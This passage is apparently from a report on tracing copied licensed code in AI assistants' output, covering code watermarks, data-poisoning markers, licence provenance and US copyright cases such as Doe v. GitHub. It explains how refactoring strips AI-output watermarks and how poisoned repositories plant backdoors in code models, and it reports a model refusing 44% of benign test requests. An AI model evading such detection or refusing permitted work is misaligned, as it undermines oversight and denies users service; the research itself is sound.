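The SWEET method marks only tokens whose entropy exceeds a threshold and ignores the rest when calculating z. In tests on HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems, the model StarCoder solved 33.4% at the first attempt without a watermark. With the standard green-list method, this fell to 25.3% when the watermark was strong enough to reach an AUC of 0.9 for telling marked solutions from human-written ones. With SWEET, the model still solved 32.6% at an AUC of 0.943. SWEET detected 83.5% of marked solutions and wrongly flagged fewer than 5% of human ones. The success rate dropped more on DS-1000, a set of data-science problems, where it fell from 26.3% to 18.8% when SWEET reached an AUC above 0.9.

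SWEET's detector must run a model to identify the uncertain tokens, and it works best with the original prompt, which an outside investigator seldom has. With a generic prompt, detection was worse but still better than with the standard method. Detection with a smaller model from the same family worked almost as well as with the model that generated the code.

Later methods damage the code less, but detection remains imperfect. *Optimizing Token Choice for Code Watermarking* (2025) reports that earlier watermarks reduced the success rate on HumanEval from 72% to between 58% and 62%. Its method kept the rate at 71.8%, but had a detection AUC of only 0.787.

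Another approach rewrites the code after the model has finished. In *MATRIX*, Nie, Wang and colleagues (2026) encode a message in variable names and in choices between equivalent constructions, such as a loop and a one-line list expression. They detected the mark with 99.2% accuracy and broke at most 0.14% of programs. *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* (2025) instead has a language model rephrase the code while adding a watermark. Larger models kept more programs working but left a weaker mark, probably because they concentrate more probability on a single choice for each token.

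### What refactoring does to a watermark

Programmers routinely rename variables and restructure generated code without trying to hide anything. In the green-list design, renaming a token changes its colour and the lists for the next token. In the earlier example, renaming 40 non-adjacent tokens would randomise the colours of about 80. About 48 of the other 120 tokens would still be green, as would about 20 of the randomised ones, for a total of about 68. The z score would fall from 4.9 to 2.9, below the threshold.

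The real loss is probably greater, because names make up a large share of the uncertain tokens that carry the mark. Lee and colleagues found that SWEET's AUC dropped to about 0.8 when they renamed every variable.

Having another model rewrite the code damages watermarks more. *Multi-Channel Spread-Spectrum Code Watermarking* (2026) tested marks that a program added after the code was generated. Only 32.8% survived refactoring by GPT-3.5-turbo, an old model, mainly because it left some names or structure unchanged. Refactoring by stronger models removed most of the marks.

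Some newer watermarks are designed to survive rewriting. *SWaRL* (2026) reports AUCs of 0.819 and 0.884 on a set of Python problems after two small models refactored the code. *RoCoMark* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained its watermark against a model that kept finding new ways to rewrite the code. Its AUC averaged 0.742 after rewriting by five models, including GPT-5.5. SWaRL's higher figures may partly reflect weaker rewriting.

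*SynMark* (2026) chooses its lists based on what the preceding code does rather than its exact tokens, so renaming is less likely to change them. It recovered hidden messages from renamed code better than earlier methods did.

### Watermarks in commercial assistants

Watermarks have reached commercial assistants because the EU AI Act requires providers to mark AI-generated content. The EU's final code of practice requires a watermark on free-form text longer than 200 tokens, according to the law firm Freshfields. The first draft, reproduced in *Prima bozza del Codice di condotta sulla trasparenza nei contenuti generati* (2025), listed software code as an open technical question.

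Anthropic's Claude models use a version of SynthID-Text, a watermarking method from Google DeepMind, according to the company's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026). When several words would do, the model chooses between them using a secret key and the preceding words instead of a random number. The watermark doesn't apply where the output has to be exact, so code generally contains less of it than prose, and much of the watermark in code may be in the comments. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* says the watermark also covers the programming tool Claude Code.

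The employer in the example probably couldn't check for this watermark. Anthropic offers its detector only in a private preview, which is open to groups such as regulators and researchers, and to selected firms that need it to comply with the Act. Testing without the key is unreliable. Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.1 has a watermark, but Desyatirikov (2026), in *Watermark Claims Under Test*, ran a published test on it in ten configurations and never detected one. The same test did detect SynthID-Text on an open model. A redesigned test found a pattern in Fable's word choices, but the result was inconclusive because Fable refused 44% of the requests, and did so more often in some contexts than in others. An unmarked open model later showed a pattern of similar size.

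A positive result would also have limited value. Anthropic says its watermark can't distinguish text Claude wrote from text Claude heavily edited, and that the watermark has no bearing on who is legally responsible. If the programmer had pasted in the GPL-2.0 function and asked Claude to rework it, the reworked code could contain a watermark.

### Why copied code carries little watermark

A model that has memorized a passage gives nearly every correct token a probability close to 1, so the watermark can barely influence which tokens it picks. Suppose the correct token has a probability of 0.999 and is red, while every alternative is green. With δ = 2, the model still picks the correct token 99.3% of the time. Kirchenbauer and colleagues found that the outputs their detector missed typically involved memorized text.

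For exact copies, a simpler reason is that a green-list detector examines only the tokens, which are the same as in the human-written original. The copy and the original therefore get essentially the same score, so a detector that flagged the copy would also flag the original.

*Can Watermarking Large Language Models Prevent Copyrighted Text Generation* (2024) found that watermarks make copyrighted text less likely to appear in a model's output. But the effect is weakest on the passages that the model has memorized best. For a 400-token function with a probability of 0.99 per token, a watermark with γ = 0.25 and δ = 2 would reduce the chance of an exact copy from 2% to roughly 0.03%. At 0.999 per token, it would reduce the chance only from 67% to about 44%. Strongly memorized code can therefore still appear in the output of a watermarked model, and it will look unmarked.

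An edited copy can contain a weak watermark. Suppose the 40-line function has 400 tokens, of which the model copied 340 and chose 60 freely. If a quarter of the copied tokens and half of the others are green, the total is 115 instead of the 100 expected by chance, and z is only 1.7. A newly written function of the same length with 40% green tokens would have a z of 6.9.

A low score still can't be used to test for copying, because human-written, conventional and heavily refactored code also score low. A high score doesn't rule out copying either, since public repositories now contain AI-written code, and an exact copy of marked code includes the mark.

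Watermarks may even make a rights holder's task harder. The 2024 study found that they interfere with membership inference.

### Planting markers in published code

A planted marker gives a rights holder a stronger test of whether a developer trained on a project. *CoProtector* (2021) was an early proposal to publish repositories of deliberately harmful code, clearly labelled as poisoned. Collectors who respect the labels skip these repositories, but a developer who ignores them gets a worse model with a hidden backdoor, which authors can later trigger to produce an unusual response as evidence.

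*CodeMark* (Sun, 2023) marks code by replacing some constructions with equivalent ones, much as `n = n + 1` can replace `n += 1`, so that a model trained on the code picks up a detectable pattern. In tests on code-completion models, the mark was verifiable and didn't reduce accuracy. However, CodeMark protects whole datasets, and one project may be too small a part of a model's training data for the model to pick up the pattern.

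Copyright traps are sentences inserted into a work solely to make copying detectable, like the fictitious entries some publishers put in reference works. Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024), in *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models*, put traps in books and trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model on them. Even long traps repeated many times reached an AUC of only 0.75, which is useful evidence but far from proof for a single book.

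Random strings give the clearest statistical guarantee. *Proving membership in LLM pretraining data via data watermarks* (Wei, Wang and Jia, 2024) proposes that an author add the same random string to many documents before publishing them. Later, as in the test for a single passage, the author ranks the probability a model gives that string against the probabilities it gives to controls, which here are strings generated the same way but never published. If the published string is more probable than 999 unpublished ones, p is 1/1000.

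Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, give the general rule. If the author picks one string at random from N candidates and counts a rank of k or better as a positive result, then

$$\text{false-positive rate} \le \frac{k}{N}.$$

With ordinary functions, the controls are never perfectly comparable, so the rate is only an estimate. Random strings are comparable by design, because the author picks which one to publish at random, and that choice can't affect a model that never saw the published string. The author should keep a dated record of all the candidates, or the developer could object that the author picked the best-scoring string after the test.

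### How many copies a marker needs

Wei and colleagues estimated how many copies are needed for detection by testing hashes that already occurred in the training data of BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion weights. Hashes look like random strings and often appear in code and error messages. Detection became reliable at around 90 occurrences, with a 5% false-positive rate. At that rate, one in 20 developers who hadn't trained on the marked code would be wrongly accused, so a court case would probably need a lower rate.

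Some 128-character hashes gave very strong results after 12 occurrences, while 32-character hashes needed more than 100. Two long hashes occurred many times but gave weak results because most of the occurrences were in the same document. Spreading a marker across many files should therefore work better than repeating it in one.

In the researchers' experiments with much smaller models, marking more than 200 documents brought little benefit. Markers were harder to detect with more training data and easier to detect in larger models. When data and model size both increased, by up to sixfold, a marker in 256 documents remained detectable. An author could place a long random string in a comment next to the licence notice in every source file, so a project of 100 files would contain 100 copies.

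Data cleaning may remove these copies before training. Deduplication is a particular threat because it deletes repeated text, and a marker depends on repetition. *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024) suggests fuzzy traps, whose copies differ slightly. It argues that current quality filters wouldn't remove these traps because they resemble human writing, but that a developer who looked for them could. Random strings are more likely to be removed, since some filters delete text that is improbable or full of special characters.

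Two alternatives avoid visible random strings, but neither suits code well. Wei and colleagues also tried replacing letters with lookalikes from other alphabets. In a program, these would have to stay in comments, because a compiler doesn't recognise a keyword that contains one. *STAMP Your Content* (2025) has authors create several watermarked rephrasings of a text, publish one, and later test whether a model assigns it a higher probability than the unpublished versions. This would work better for documentation than for code.

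Random-string tests also need the probability of each token, which many commercial services don't provide. Wei and colleagues did not test whether markers survive the later training that turns a model into an assistant.

The GPL-2.0 project's author can't add a marker to data the model has already trained on. But if the project's files already contain a long hash that appears nowhere else, the author could test it in the same way. A positive result would show only that the developer trained on the project. If the function itself contained a marker, and the assistant reproduced it along with the 36 lines, the marker could also connect that training to the output.

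### Comparing the detection methods

| Method | Access needed | What a positive result shows | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching by fingerprint, exact search or embedding | The generated code and a collection to search | Similar code exists | The source isn't in the collection, or the code is conventional |
| Extraction test with unseen controls | The model's text output, or preferably token probabilities | The model learned the passage from somewhere | The controls aren't comparable, or there were too few attempts |
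| Reference model | Output from two versions of a model | The model learned the passage from data that only one version saw | Both versions saw the code, or one is simply better at programming |
| Membership inference | Usually token probabilities | The code was probably in the training data | It mistakes predictable or older code for training code |
| Influence functions | The weights and the training data | A training example made the output more probable | It gives a low score to one of many copies |
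| Output watermark | The developer's key, and for some methods a model | The model probably wrote or edited the code | Refactoring removes the mark, or the code is short, predictable or memorized |
| Planted marker | Usually token probabilities, and a marker published before training | The developer trained on the marked code | There are too few copies, or data cleaning removed them |

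## Deciding whether a match breaches a copyleft licence

The match breaches the GPL only if the GPL governs the original code, copyright protects the matching part, the assistant copied that part, and the employer fails to do something the licence requires. Even strong evidence of copying therefore doesn't settle whether the employer may sell its product. The court decisions in this section are American, and courts elsewhere may rule differently.

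### Which licence governs the original

Search results usually show a licence label, such as "GPL-2.0", beside the repository's name. This label records the licence the project declares, which may not have been checked against every file, according to *Launder-Bench* (2026), a test of whether software can detect copied projects that an AI agent has rewritten. GitHub's metadata gave a standard licence identifier for only 1,006 of the 1,510 repositories in that test.

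The matching file itself is better evidence of which licence applies. Many source files open with a header comment that names the copyright owner and the licence, and others have a one-line SPDX tag, such as `SPDX-License-Identifier: GPL-2.0-only`. The licence named there may differ from the repository's main licence, because projects often include files from elsewhere. *Ensuring Open Source Integrity* (Jahanshahi, Vasilescu and Mockus, 2026) cites a study of GitHub projects which found that, in about half of them, the main licence left out some of the licences present.

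If the file has no header, the employer has to rely on the project's licence file and notices. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) argues that these, rather than metadata, determine what a user may do. In its audit of permissively labelled GitHub applications that use AI models, about a quarter lacked the licence text, a copyright notice or both. The paper also cites a finding that 34% of GitHub repositories have no licence file. Without any licence, nobody but the owner has permission to copy the code.

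A header can also be wrong or missing because someone copied the file without its history. *File-Level Copying Is an Implicit Dependency in Open Source* (He, Mockus and colleagues, 2026) examined 690,500 cases of programmers copying files between projects. The programmers recorded where the file came from in only 4.3% of them. For example, the forum software Discourse includes an Apache-2.0 file in a GPL-2.0 repository. If the employer's function came from such a file, the employer would have to include the Apache notices but could keep its product closed source. The programming tool CodeLite has the opposite problem, because its GPL-2.0 repository contains GPL-3.0 code.

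The employer can be misled in the same way by a fork, which is a separate copy of a project that other people develop, if its licence differs from the original's. The employer therefore needs the licence of the earliest version it can find. If the GPL-2.0 project had copied the function from an MIT-licensed project, the MIT licence would govern the function, except for any original changes the GPL project made.

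Many apparent conflicts are harmless. Among project pairs that shared at least 10 files, Jahanshahi and colleagues classed 39.4% as at risk of breaching a licence, but in many of these pairs neither project had a licence. He and colleagues checked 326 apparent conflicts in popular projects by hand and confirmed only 39. In 98 cases, both projects had taken the code from the same third party. In 43, the copying had gone in the other direction, and in 35, the same person or organisation owned both projects.

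Another 16 cases involved dual licensing, in which an owner offers the same code under more than one licence. Oracle, for example, offered its Java code under the GPL, under a licence for firms that write their own version of the code, and under a paid commercial licence (*Oracle America, Inc. v. Google Inc.*, Federal Circuit, 2014). If the GPL-2.0 project has a similar arrangement, the employer could buy a commercial licence and keep its source code private. Until it does, it has only the permission the GPL gives.

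### Copyleft code in training sets labelled permissive

A developer's claim to have trained a model only on permissively licensed code makes a copyleft source less likely but doesn't rule one out. In *An Exploratory Investigation into Code License Infringements*, Katzy, Popescu and colleagues (2024) found copyleft code in all six public training sets they examined, including the two whose creators described their code as permissive.

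The researchers identified 53 language models trained on whole code files and obtained the training sets that were freely available. They downloaded 35 million files from GitHub repositories under GPL-2.0, GPL-3.0 or the AGPL, using up to 10,000 repositories for each of 32 programming languages. They compared hashes to count the files in each training set that were identical to these copyleft files. They also searched the comments at the top of the training files for the names of the same licences.

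| Training set | Described as permissive | Files | Identical to a copyleft file | Opening comment names a copyleft licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Stack v1 | Yes | 262.7 million | 6.14% | 0.78% |
| RedPajama | Yes | 28.8 million | 5.49% | 0.05% |
| The Pile | No | 18.0 million | 22.80% | 4.56% |
| CodeParrot | No | 18.7 million | 14.34% | 15.21% |
| GitHub-Code | No | 115.1 million | 4.81% | 6.56% |
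| CodeClippy | No | 71.1 million | 11.24% | 3.97% |

Of the 514 million files, 38 million were exact duplicates of copyleft files. Of the 171 million opening comments, 16 million named a strong copyleft licence (the GPL or AGPL), and another 11 million named neither but discouraged copying. One comment in RedPajama, for example, described the code as proprietary and confidential and prohibited its use without the company's consent.

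The two datasets described as permissive contain 17.7 million of the duplicates but only 2.1 million of the copyleft comments. Their creators chose code by its repository's licence, which seems to have removed most files with a visible copyleft notice but was much less effective against files that also exist in copyleft projects. The Stack v1 had a higher share of duplicates than GitHub-Code, which had no licence filter.

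A duplicate doesn't show which project copied the other. A GPL project may have taken a file from an MIT project, in which case the file belongs in a permissive training set. The 17.7 million duplicates therefore aren't all licensing mistakes. But the search missed many copies, because changing the indentation or deleting a licence notice gives a file a different hash. The comments are more direct evidence, although some of those files may offer a choice of licences.

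Later datasets were meant to improve on this. The Stack v2 contains files that its creators identified as permissively licensed or as having no licence, and authors can ask to have their code removed. In *Cracks in The Stack*, Jahanshahi and Mockus (2025) checked the dataset's 583 million files against World of Code, an archive of the history of nearly all public projects. About 90 million of the files appeared in more than one project. For 67% of these, The Stack v2 listed a source other than the earliest project in the archive.

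The Stack v2 contained about 2.9 million files from projects with restrictive licences, which include copyleft licences. It labelled 1.0 million of these files permissive and listed the other 1.9 million as having no licence. Its most heavily deduplicated version still contained about 286,000 such files. These figures are based on each project's overall licence, so some individual files may have had permissive terms.

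*The Common Pile v0.1* (2025) is stricter about repositories with several licences and accepts one only if every licence found in it is open. But it relies on The Stack v2's licence detection, so it can still include a copyleft file that someone copied into another project without its licence notice.

### Whether copyright protects the matching part

Copyright covers original code, meaning code the author wrote independently and with at least a little creativity. It covers how the author expressed an idea but not the idea, method or procedure itself. Another programmer may therefore read a GPL function, work out its method and write different code that does the same thing. A type 4 clone, which has the same behaviour in different code, is much less likely to infringe than a renamed copy, unless it follows the original's structure closely.

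Some code is unprotected even though a person wrote it without copying. If an idea can be expressed in only a few ways, the idea and its expression merge, and copyright protects neither. Courts also exclude standard elements that any programmer would include in that kind of program, and code that had to be written a certain way to be efficient or meet outside requirements. The programmer Philip Greenspun gives the example of a call to a standard library that is the only way to display text on an Android phone.

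The leading method for separating protected from unprotected code comes from the Second Circuit's *Computer Associates International, Inc. v. Altai, Inc.* (1992). It has three steps:

1. Abstraction divides the original program into levels, from its overall purpose down to individual lines.
2. Filtration removes ideas, standard elements, code dictated by efficiency or outside requirements, and anything in the public domain.
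3. Comparison asks how much of the remaining code appears in the other program.

Courts designed the full test for non-literal copying, such as taking a program's structure. If someone has copied a distinct piece of code word for word, a court can go almost straight to filtration, as the Federal Circuit notes in *Oracle*. The employer's function falls between literal and non-literal copying because its variables have new names, though renaming variables doesn't make a copy original. Filtration matters for both kinds of copying.

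Filtration would remove all or nearly all of a ten-line loop that opens a file, skips blank lines, splits the other lines at commas and stores the results, because most programmers would write it in much the same way. Suppose instead that the 36 matching lines pair customers' payments with invoices. They try exact amounts first, then combinations of invoices, and settle ties with a scoring formula that the original author made up. Many other designs would work. If 5 of the lines call a database library, 6 follow the bank's file format and 4 are routine checks, 21 lines remain for comparison. Matching all 21 in the same order would support a strong claim, though the employer could still write its own code using the general scoring method.

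The number of matching lines isn't decisive. In *Oracle*, Google had copied a nine-line Java function called rangeCheck into Android. Google argued that nine lines were insignificant beside the 2.8 million in the Java packages. The Federal Circuit upheld the jury's finding of infringement and rejected the idea of a minimum number of lines. An expert had testified that an Android device used the function 2,600 times while starting up. But Google admitted the copying and argued only that the amount was negligible, so the court didn't examine whether such a simple function was original. The ruling is therefore weak support for claiming copyright in every nine-line function.

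The larger dispute concerned declaring code, the lines that give a function's name and inputs so other programs can use it. Google had copied the declarations from 37 Java packages and written nearly all of the code that implements them itself. The district court held that the declarations and their organisation weren't copyrightable. The Federal Circuit disagreed, partly because Java's designers could have chosen many other arrangements.

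The Supreme Court ruled for Google in 2021 without deciding whether copyright covered the declarations. It assumed "purely for argument's sake" that it did, according to Fed Circuit Blog's *Google LLC v. Oracle America, Inc.*, and held that copying roughly 11,500 lines was fair use. The decision therefore doesn't establish that code is free to copy because it is functional. The law firm CLL notes that the Court particularly emphasized the copied code's role in a user interface, which programmers had to know in order to write Java programs. The employer's 36 lines implement functions behind an interface, so the decision helps the employer less than it helped Google.

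The Ninth Circuit, which covers California, treats merger and standard elements as defences to infringement, so the employer would have to show that the 36 lines were the usual or only sensible way to do the job. Evidence that predates the project, such as textbooks and older programs, would help.

### Whether the assistant copied it

Because independent creation is lawful, a rights holder has to prove copying. Few defendants admit copying as Google did, so courts usually infer it from access (a reasonable opportunity to see the original) and similarities that are hard to explain otherwise. A striking similarity can make up for weak evidence of access. Substantial similarity is a separate test, used in the final comparison to decide whether the defendant took enough of the protected code to infringe.

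The Altai case shows that independent work can change the outcome. Altai's job-scheduling program had a component called OSCAR, which let it run on different operating systems. Version 3.4 of OSCAR contained code that an employee had copied from his former employer, Computer Associates. The court awarded Computer Associates $364,444. Altai had other programmers rewrite the copied parts without seeing the original, and the court found that the new version, OSCAR 3.5, wasn't substantially similar.

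These decisions predate code models and don't settle whether a programmer who has never seen the original can be treated as having had access to it because the model was trained on it. A rights holder can argue that the system that wrote the function had access to the original through its training data. US courts also recognise unconscious copying. One court held that George Harrison's "My Sweet Lord" infringed the copyright in an earlier song even though he hadn't meant to copy it. An employer that lets a model write its code arguably shouldn't be in a better position than one whose programmer read the original years ago and forgot it.

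It would be sensible to accept proof that the model was trained on a file as evidence of access, but still require evidence that the output came from the original. The tests with comparable unseen functions and an older model can provide that evidence. The employer can object that a file's presence among billions of others doesn't show that the model retained any of it. This is a good argument against treating training as proof of copying, but a weaker one against treating it as access, since access only establishes an opportunity to copy.

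A rights holder might not need to prove anything about the model's training. If the GPL-2.0 project is popular and the programmer has worked with it, a court could find that the programmer had direct access to its code. The employer should therefore ask what the programmer had read or used, as well as what the model was trained on.

### Whether the employer has missed a duty

GPL-2.0's duties begin with distribution, so the employer has not breached any of them while it uses the function only inside the firm. Sending a trial version to one customer is enough to trigger them. If the product is a website, code that runs in visitors' browsers also counts as distributed because the site sends each visitor a copy, but code that stays on the firm's server does not.

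Once the employer distributes the product, it matters how much of it the GPL covers. The Free Software Foundation holds that the licence covers everything in the same executable file. *License Compliance in Open Source Cybersecurity Projects* (2026) likewise warns that proprietary code distributed with GPL code as part of a larger program can often count as part of the covered work.

Supporters of a narrower reading point out that GPL-2.0 defines a work based on the program as a "derivative work under copyright law". They argue that a licence can set conditions only for uses that need the copyright owner's permission, so a separately written module doesn't fall under the GPL just because it calls a GPL library. Supporters of the broader reading reply that the same definition includes any work containing part of the program.

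Most of this dispute is about libraries and separate modules, so it offers limited help to a firm that has pasted a GPL function into its own source code. On either reading, the firm's product contains a portion of the GPL program. If the function were instead in a small helper program that ran separately and exchanged only files with the main product, the firm would have a better argument that the GPL applied to the helper alone. GPL-2.0 also states that merely storing an unrelated program on the same disk as a GPL program doesn't bring the unrelated program under the licence.

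Katzy and colleagues warn that including copyleft code could in theory force a firm to open its whole codebase, but the firm's code wouldn't automatically become GPL software. A firm that refuses the GPL's terms has no permission to distribute the copied code, and can avoid further infringement by removing it.

Jahanshahi and colleagues recount that several companies agreed to publish source code after the developers of BusyBox, a GPL-licensed set of system tools, sued them. But those companies had shipped BusyBox itself without its source code or licence text, so their settlements don't show how a court would treat 36 copied lines in a large product.

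In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), the Federal Circuit rejected an argument similar to one a firm might make here, that ignoring these conditions only breaks a contract. Robert Jacobsen had published software for controlling model railways under the Artistic License, an open-source licence. Katzer used some of the code in a commercial product without following the terms. The trial court had considered the licence so broad that Jacobsen could sue only for breach of contract, and it had refused to order Katzer to stop.

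The Federal Circuit set that decision aside, holding that the terms were conditions on the permission to copy (Creative Commons, *Jacobsen v Katzer*). Someone who copies without meeting the conditions is outside the licence and infringes copyright. The wording mattered because the licence introduced each condition with "provided that" (Stanford CIS, 2008).

GPL-2.0 uses the same phrase before its conditions on distributing modified works, and it ends the permission of anyone who distributes the program in breach of its terms. The reasoning in *Jacobsen* therefore fits the GPL well. The court was reviewing a preliminary order and sent the case back, so it didn't decide every issue. But an employer that sells the product without meeting the GPL's conditions should expect a copyright claim, which can lead to stronger remedies than a contract claim.

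### Whether copying a short passage is fair use

Even if the employer copied protected code and ignored the licence, the copying may still be fair use under US law, which courts decide by weighing four factors together. This is separate from whether training a model on the code is fair use, because the employer is using the function in a product and hasn't trained a model.

| Factor | For fair use | Against fair use |
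|---|---|---|
| Purpose of the use | The function is part of a new and different product | The product is commercial, and the function does the same job as before |
| Nature of the original | Code is functional and gets weaker protection than fiction | The author made creative choices that the task didn't require |
| Amount taken | The passage is a tiny part of the project | The passage is a complete and important function |
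| Effect on the market | Customers won't buy the product as a substitute for the GPL project | The owner sells commercial licences for the same code |

The third factor compares the passage with the original work, not the employer's product. If the original project has 20,000 lines, a 36-line match is only 0.18% of it, which favours the employer. However, the nine lines of rangeCheck were a far smaller share of Java, and the court still did not consider them negligible. That part of the ruling was not about fair use, but it suggests that a court would also look at how important the lines were.

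Market harm is harder to assess when the owner gives the code away. The employer can argue that the project hasn't lost a sale, but the owner can reply that the court in *Jacobsen* recognised economic interests beyond payment, such as attracting users and collaborators to the original project. The Federal Circuit also requires courts to consider what would happen if the same conduct became widespread. One copied function may have no measurable effect, but the GPL would be much less valuable to its users if every firm could take functions without sharing anything in return.

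*Google v. Oracle* is the employer's best precedent because the Supreme Court found that a large commercial copy of code was fair use, but the Court's reasons don't fit the employer's situation well. According to the U.S. Copyright Office, the Court held that creating new declarations that programmers would want to use would have been prohibitively expensive. The Court also attributed Oracle's losses to programmers having grown used to the existing commands, not to the code's expressive qualities.

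A programmer could probably write a different version of the employer's 36 lines in a day or two, and nobody outside the firm needs to know the names or structure used in them, so the employer has little reason to copy them except to save time. Fair use would be a stronger defence if the passage were shorter, mostly dictated by its function or necessary for the product to work with other software. For a distinctive routine in a closed-source product, the defence is too uncertain to justify shipping the code.

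## Claims against model developers in the United States

The owner of the GPL-2.0 function could also sue the company that trained the model for copying the project for training, omitting the copyright notice, or reproducing the function in the model's output. Courts have ruled on training with books and legal texts, and the Ninth Circuit has ruled on missing notices in generated code. A federal judge in California is now considering copied output in a case about song lyrics.

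### The complaint against Copilot

Two anonymous programmers sued GitHub, Microsoft and OpenAI in November 2022 (Levi, Ghaemmaghami and Morgan, *Motion To Dismiss Ruling Provides Further Insight Into How Courts View AI*, 2024). Others joined later. They didn't sue for copyright infringement, which the law firm Skadden (2023) attributes to their open-source licences. Such licences generally don't restrict how people use the code, so the programmers couldn't argue that training on it was unlawful. But 11 of the licences GitHub offers its users require anyone who passes on a copy to credit the owner and include the copyright notice and licence.

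Registration may be another reason. The owner of a US work must register the copyright before suing for infringement, and many open-source programmers never do. Courts generally don't require registration for a claim under section 1202 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 (DMCA). Section 1202 protects copyright management information (CMI), meaning the author names, copyright notices and licence terms attached to a work.

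Section 1202(b) prohibits intentionally removing or altering CMI, and distributing works or CMI while knowing that the CMI has been removed or altered without permission. In each case, the defendant must also know, or have reason to know, that the act will help or hide an infringement. Damages are $2,500 to $25,000 per violation. The complaint estimated that Copilot had 1.2 million users and assumed that each had received one piece of copied code. It counted three violations per copy, for the missing name, notice and licence terms, for a total of 3.6 million violations, or $9 billion at the minimum rate.

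One example in the complaint came from *Eloquent JavaScript*, an online textbook. Given the opening of a function called `isEven`, Codex wrote the solution to one of the book's exercises, followed by the book's test lines, one of which had "??" in place of an answer. A programmer starting from scratch would be unlikely to include that line. But none of the plaintiffs had written the textbook.

In May 2023, Judge Jon Tigar ruled that the programmers couldn't seek damages because none of them had shown Copilot reproducing their own code. They could still seek a court order to prevent future copying. Tigar also dismissed most of the other claims, including fraud and interference with contracts, according to Knowing Machines' *Doe 1 v. GitHub*. The main claims about copyright management information (CMI) and the claim for breach of the open-source licences survived.

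The programmers then added examples of their own code. In January 2024, Tigar allowed the programmers with such examples to seek damages. He dismissed claims under California law, such as negligence and unjust enrichment, because federal copyright law overrides state claims that protect the same rights. WIPO's *Doe 1 v. GitHub, Inc* (2024) summarises this ruling.

### Whether the copy must be identical

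The amended complaint alleged that Copilot's output was often a verbatim copy but "even more often" a modified one, which made trivial changes or used different code for the same algorithm. This allegation fits the research on code models, which memorize code mostly in approximate form, but it hurt the programmers' case because Tigar held that section 1202(b) applies only if the CMI is missing from an identical copy. Sinatra (2024), in *How A 9th Circ. Identicality Ruling Could Affect AI Cos*, calls this the "identicality" requirement.

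The programmers amended the CMI claim again, and on June 24, 2024, Tigar dismissed it without permission to amend it further. He gave little weight to a study of memorization that they cited, partly because it had found that Copilot rarely reproduces memorized code in ordinary use. That was a fair reading of the evidence on how often copying happens, but a low overall rate is weak evidence about whether a particular function is a copy.

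Under Tigar's rule, the 40-line function in the running example could not support a CMI claim, because it has new variable names and four edited lines.

Tigar certified the question for an early appeal on September 27, 2024, according to Venable's *DMCA Question Certified for Appellate Court in Action Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The programmers would normally have had to wait until the case ended to appeal. Their lawyers, the Joseph Saveri Law Firm (2024), told the Ninth Circuit that courts disagreed about identicality. The court accepted the appeal on December 19, according to Mealey's *9th Circuit Accepts Appeal In GitHub DMCA AI Case* (2025).

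### The arguments on appeal

Section 1202(b) doesn't contain the word "identical". In the *Doe 1 Appellant Brief April 9 2025* (2025), the programmers argued from the statute's text, context and purpose that it also covers altered copies. Otherwise, someone could take a whole program, delete the author's name, change one line and escape liability. The Authors Guild and several publishers' associations supported the programmers, according to *Doe 1 v. Github* from ChatGPT Is Eating the World.

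GitHub, Microsoft and OpenAI called the identicality requirement a straw man. They argued that the statute requires someone to remove or alter the CMI on an existing work, and that a model that writes new code without a notice hasn't removed one. They also argued that the programmers' theory would have untenable results.

Two technology trade groups, CCIA and the Chamber of Progress, similarly argued in a joint brief that nobody has to put CMI on a new work just because it resembles an older one (CCIA, *Doe v. Github*, 2026). CCIA warns that such a duty would create uncertainty for online services and individual users as well as AI developers. Two digital-rights groups, EFF and Public Knowledge (2025), also filed a brief against the programmers' reading.

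In the *Appellants’ Reply Brief* (2025), the programmers answered that they had alleged removal from existing works and weren't asking for a general right to be credited.

The warning about individual users is somewhat overstated, because a defendant must also know that copyright management information (CMI) is missing and have reason to know that this will help or hide an infringement. A programmer who independently wrote similar code wouldn't meet that condition. But the companies' reading fits the words "remove" and "alter" better, and it fits how models work, since a model can write out a memorized function without producing the notice. The programmers would have had a stronger case if they could have shown that a model produced the notice and a later step deleted it.

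### The Ninth Circuit's decision

The appeals court heard the case in February 2026 and ruled for the companies on September 16. It first held that the programmers had standing, meaning a sufficient personal stake to sue, because they had plausibly alleged a substantial risk that Copilot would reproduce their code without attribution. The complaint said this risk was "only increasing as the model scales", which is consistent with the finding that larger models generally memorize more code.

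The programmers still lost, because their allegations about Copilot's output did not show that the companies had removed or altered copyright management information (CMI) from copies of existing works, as a claim requires. The Ninth Circuit held that Copilot and Codex "create new works that never contained" the CMI. In a passage that CCIA quotes, the court said that "merely alleging that a similar or derivative work does not include the CMI" was not enough.

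Tigar asked how closely the output matched the original, while the appeals court asked what had happened to the notice. An exact copy may not be enough to support a claim, since the complaint had alleged identical copies as well as "essentially verbatim" ones. But changing a few variable names doesn't automatically defeat a claim. CCIA notes that similarity can still be circumstantial evidence that someone removed the copyright management information (CMI).

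The most debatable step in the ruling is the court's description of the output as new. If Copilot writes out a memorized function exactly, the result would normally be a copy under copyright law, not a new work. The ruling is easier to defend on the ground that section 1202(b) covers the removal of notices, while ordinary infringement law covers the copied code. In *Victory! Appeals Court Rejects Expansive New Copyright Claim*, Mullin (2026) welcomed, on behalf of EFF, the court's refusal to turn a narrow provision into a new source of liability.

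A coding agent could produce a clearer case of removal. Suppose it downloads a GPL file, deletes the notice at the top and pastes the rest into a product. The downloaded copy had copyright management information (CMI), and the agent's log would show the deletion.

The programmers have until December 15, 2026, to ask the Supreme Court to review the ruling, unless an extension or a petition for rehearing changes the date. Their two claims for breach of contract, one based on the open-source licences and the other on GitHub's own policies, weren't part of the appeal. These claims are attractive because fair use is a defence to infringement but not to breach of contract.

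The licence claim is weaker if training and output are fair use, because the companies then didn't need a licence and can argue that they never agreed to one. GPL-2.0 itself states that nobody is required to accept it, because nobody has signed it. The programmers would also have to put a value on the breach, which is difficult for code they gave away.

### Notices removed before training

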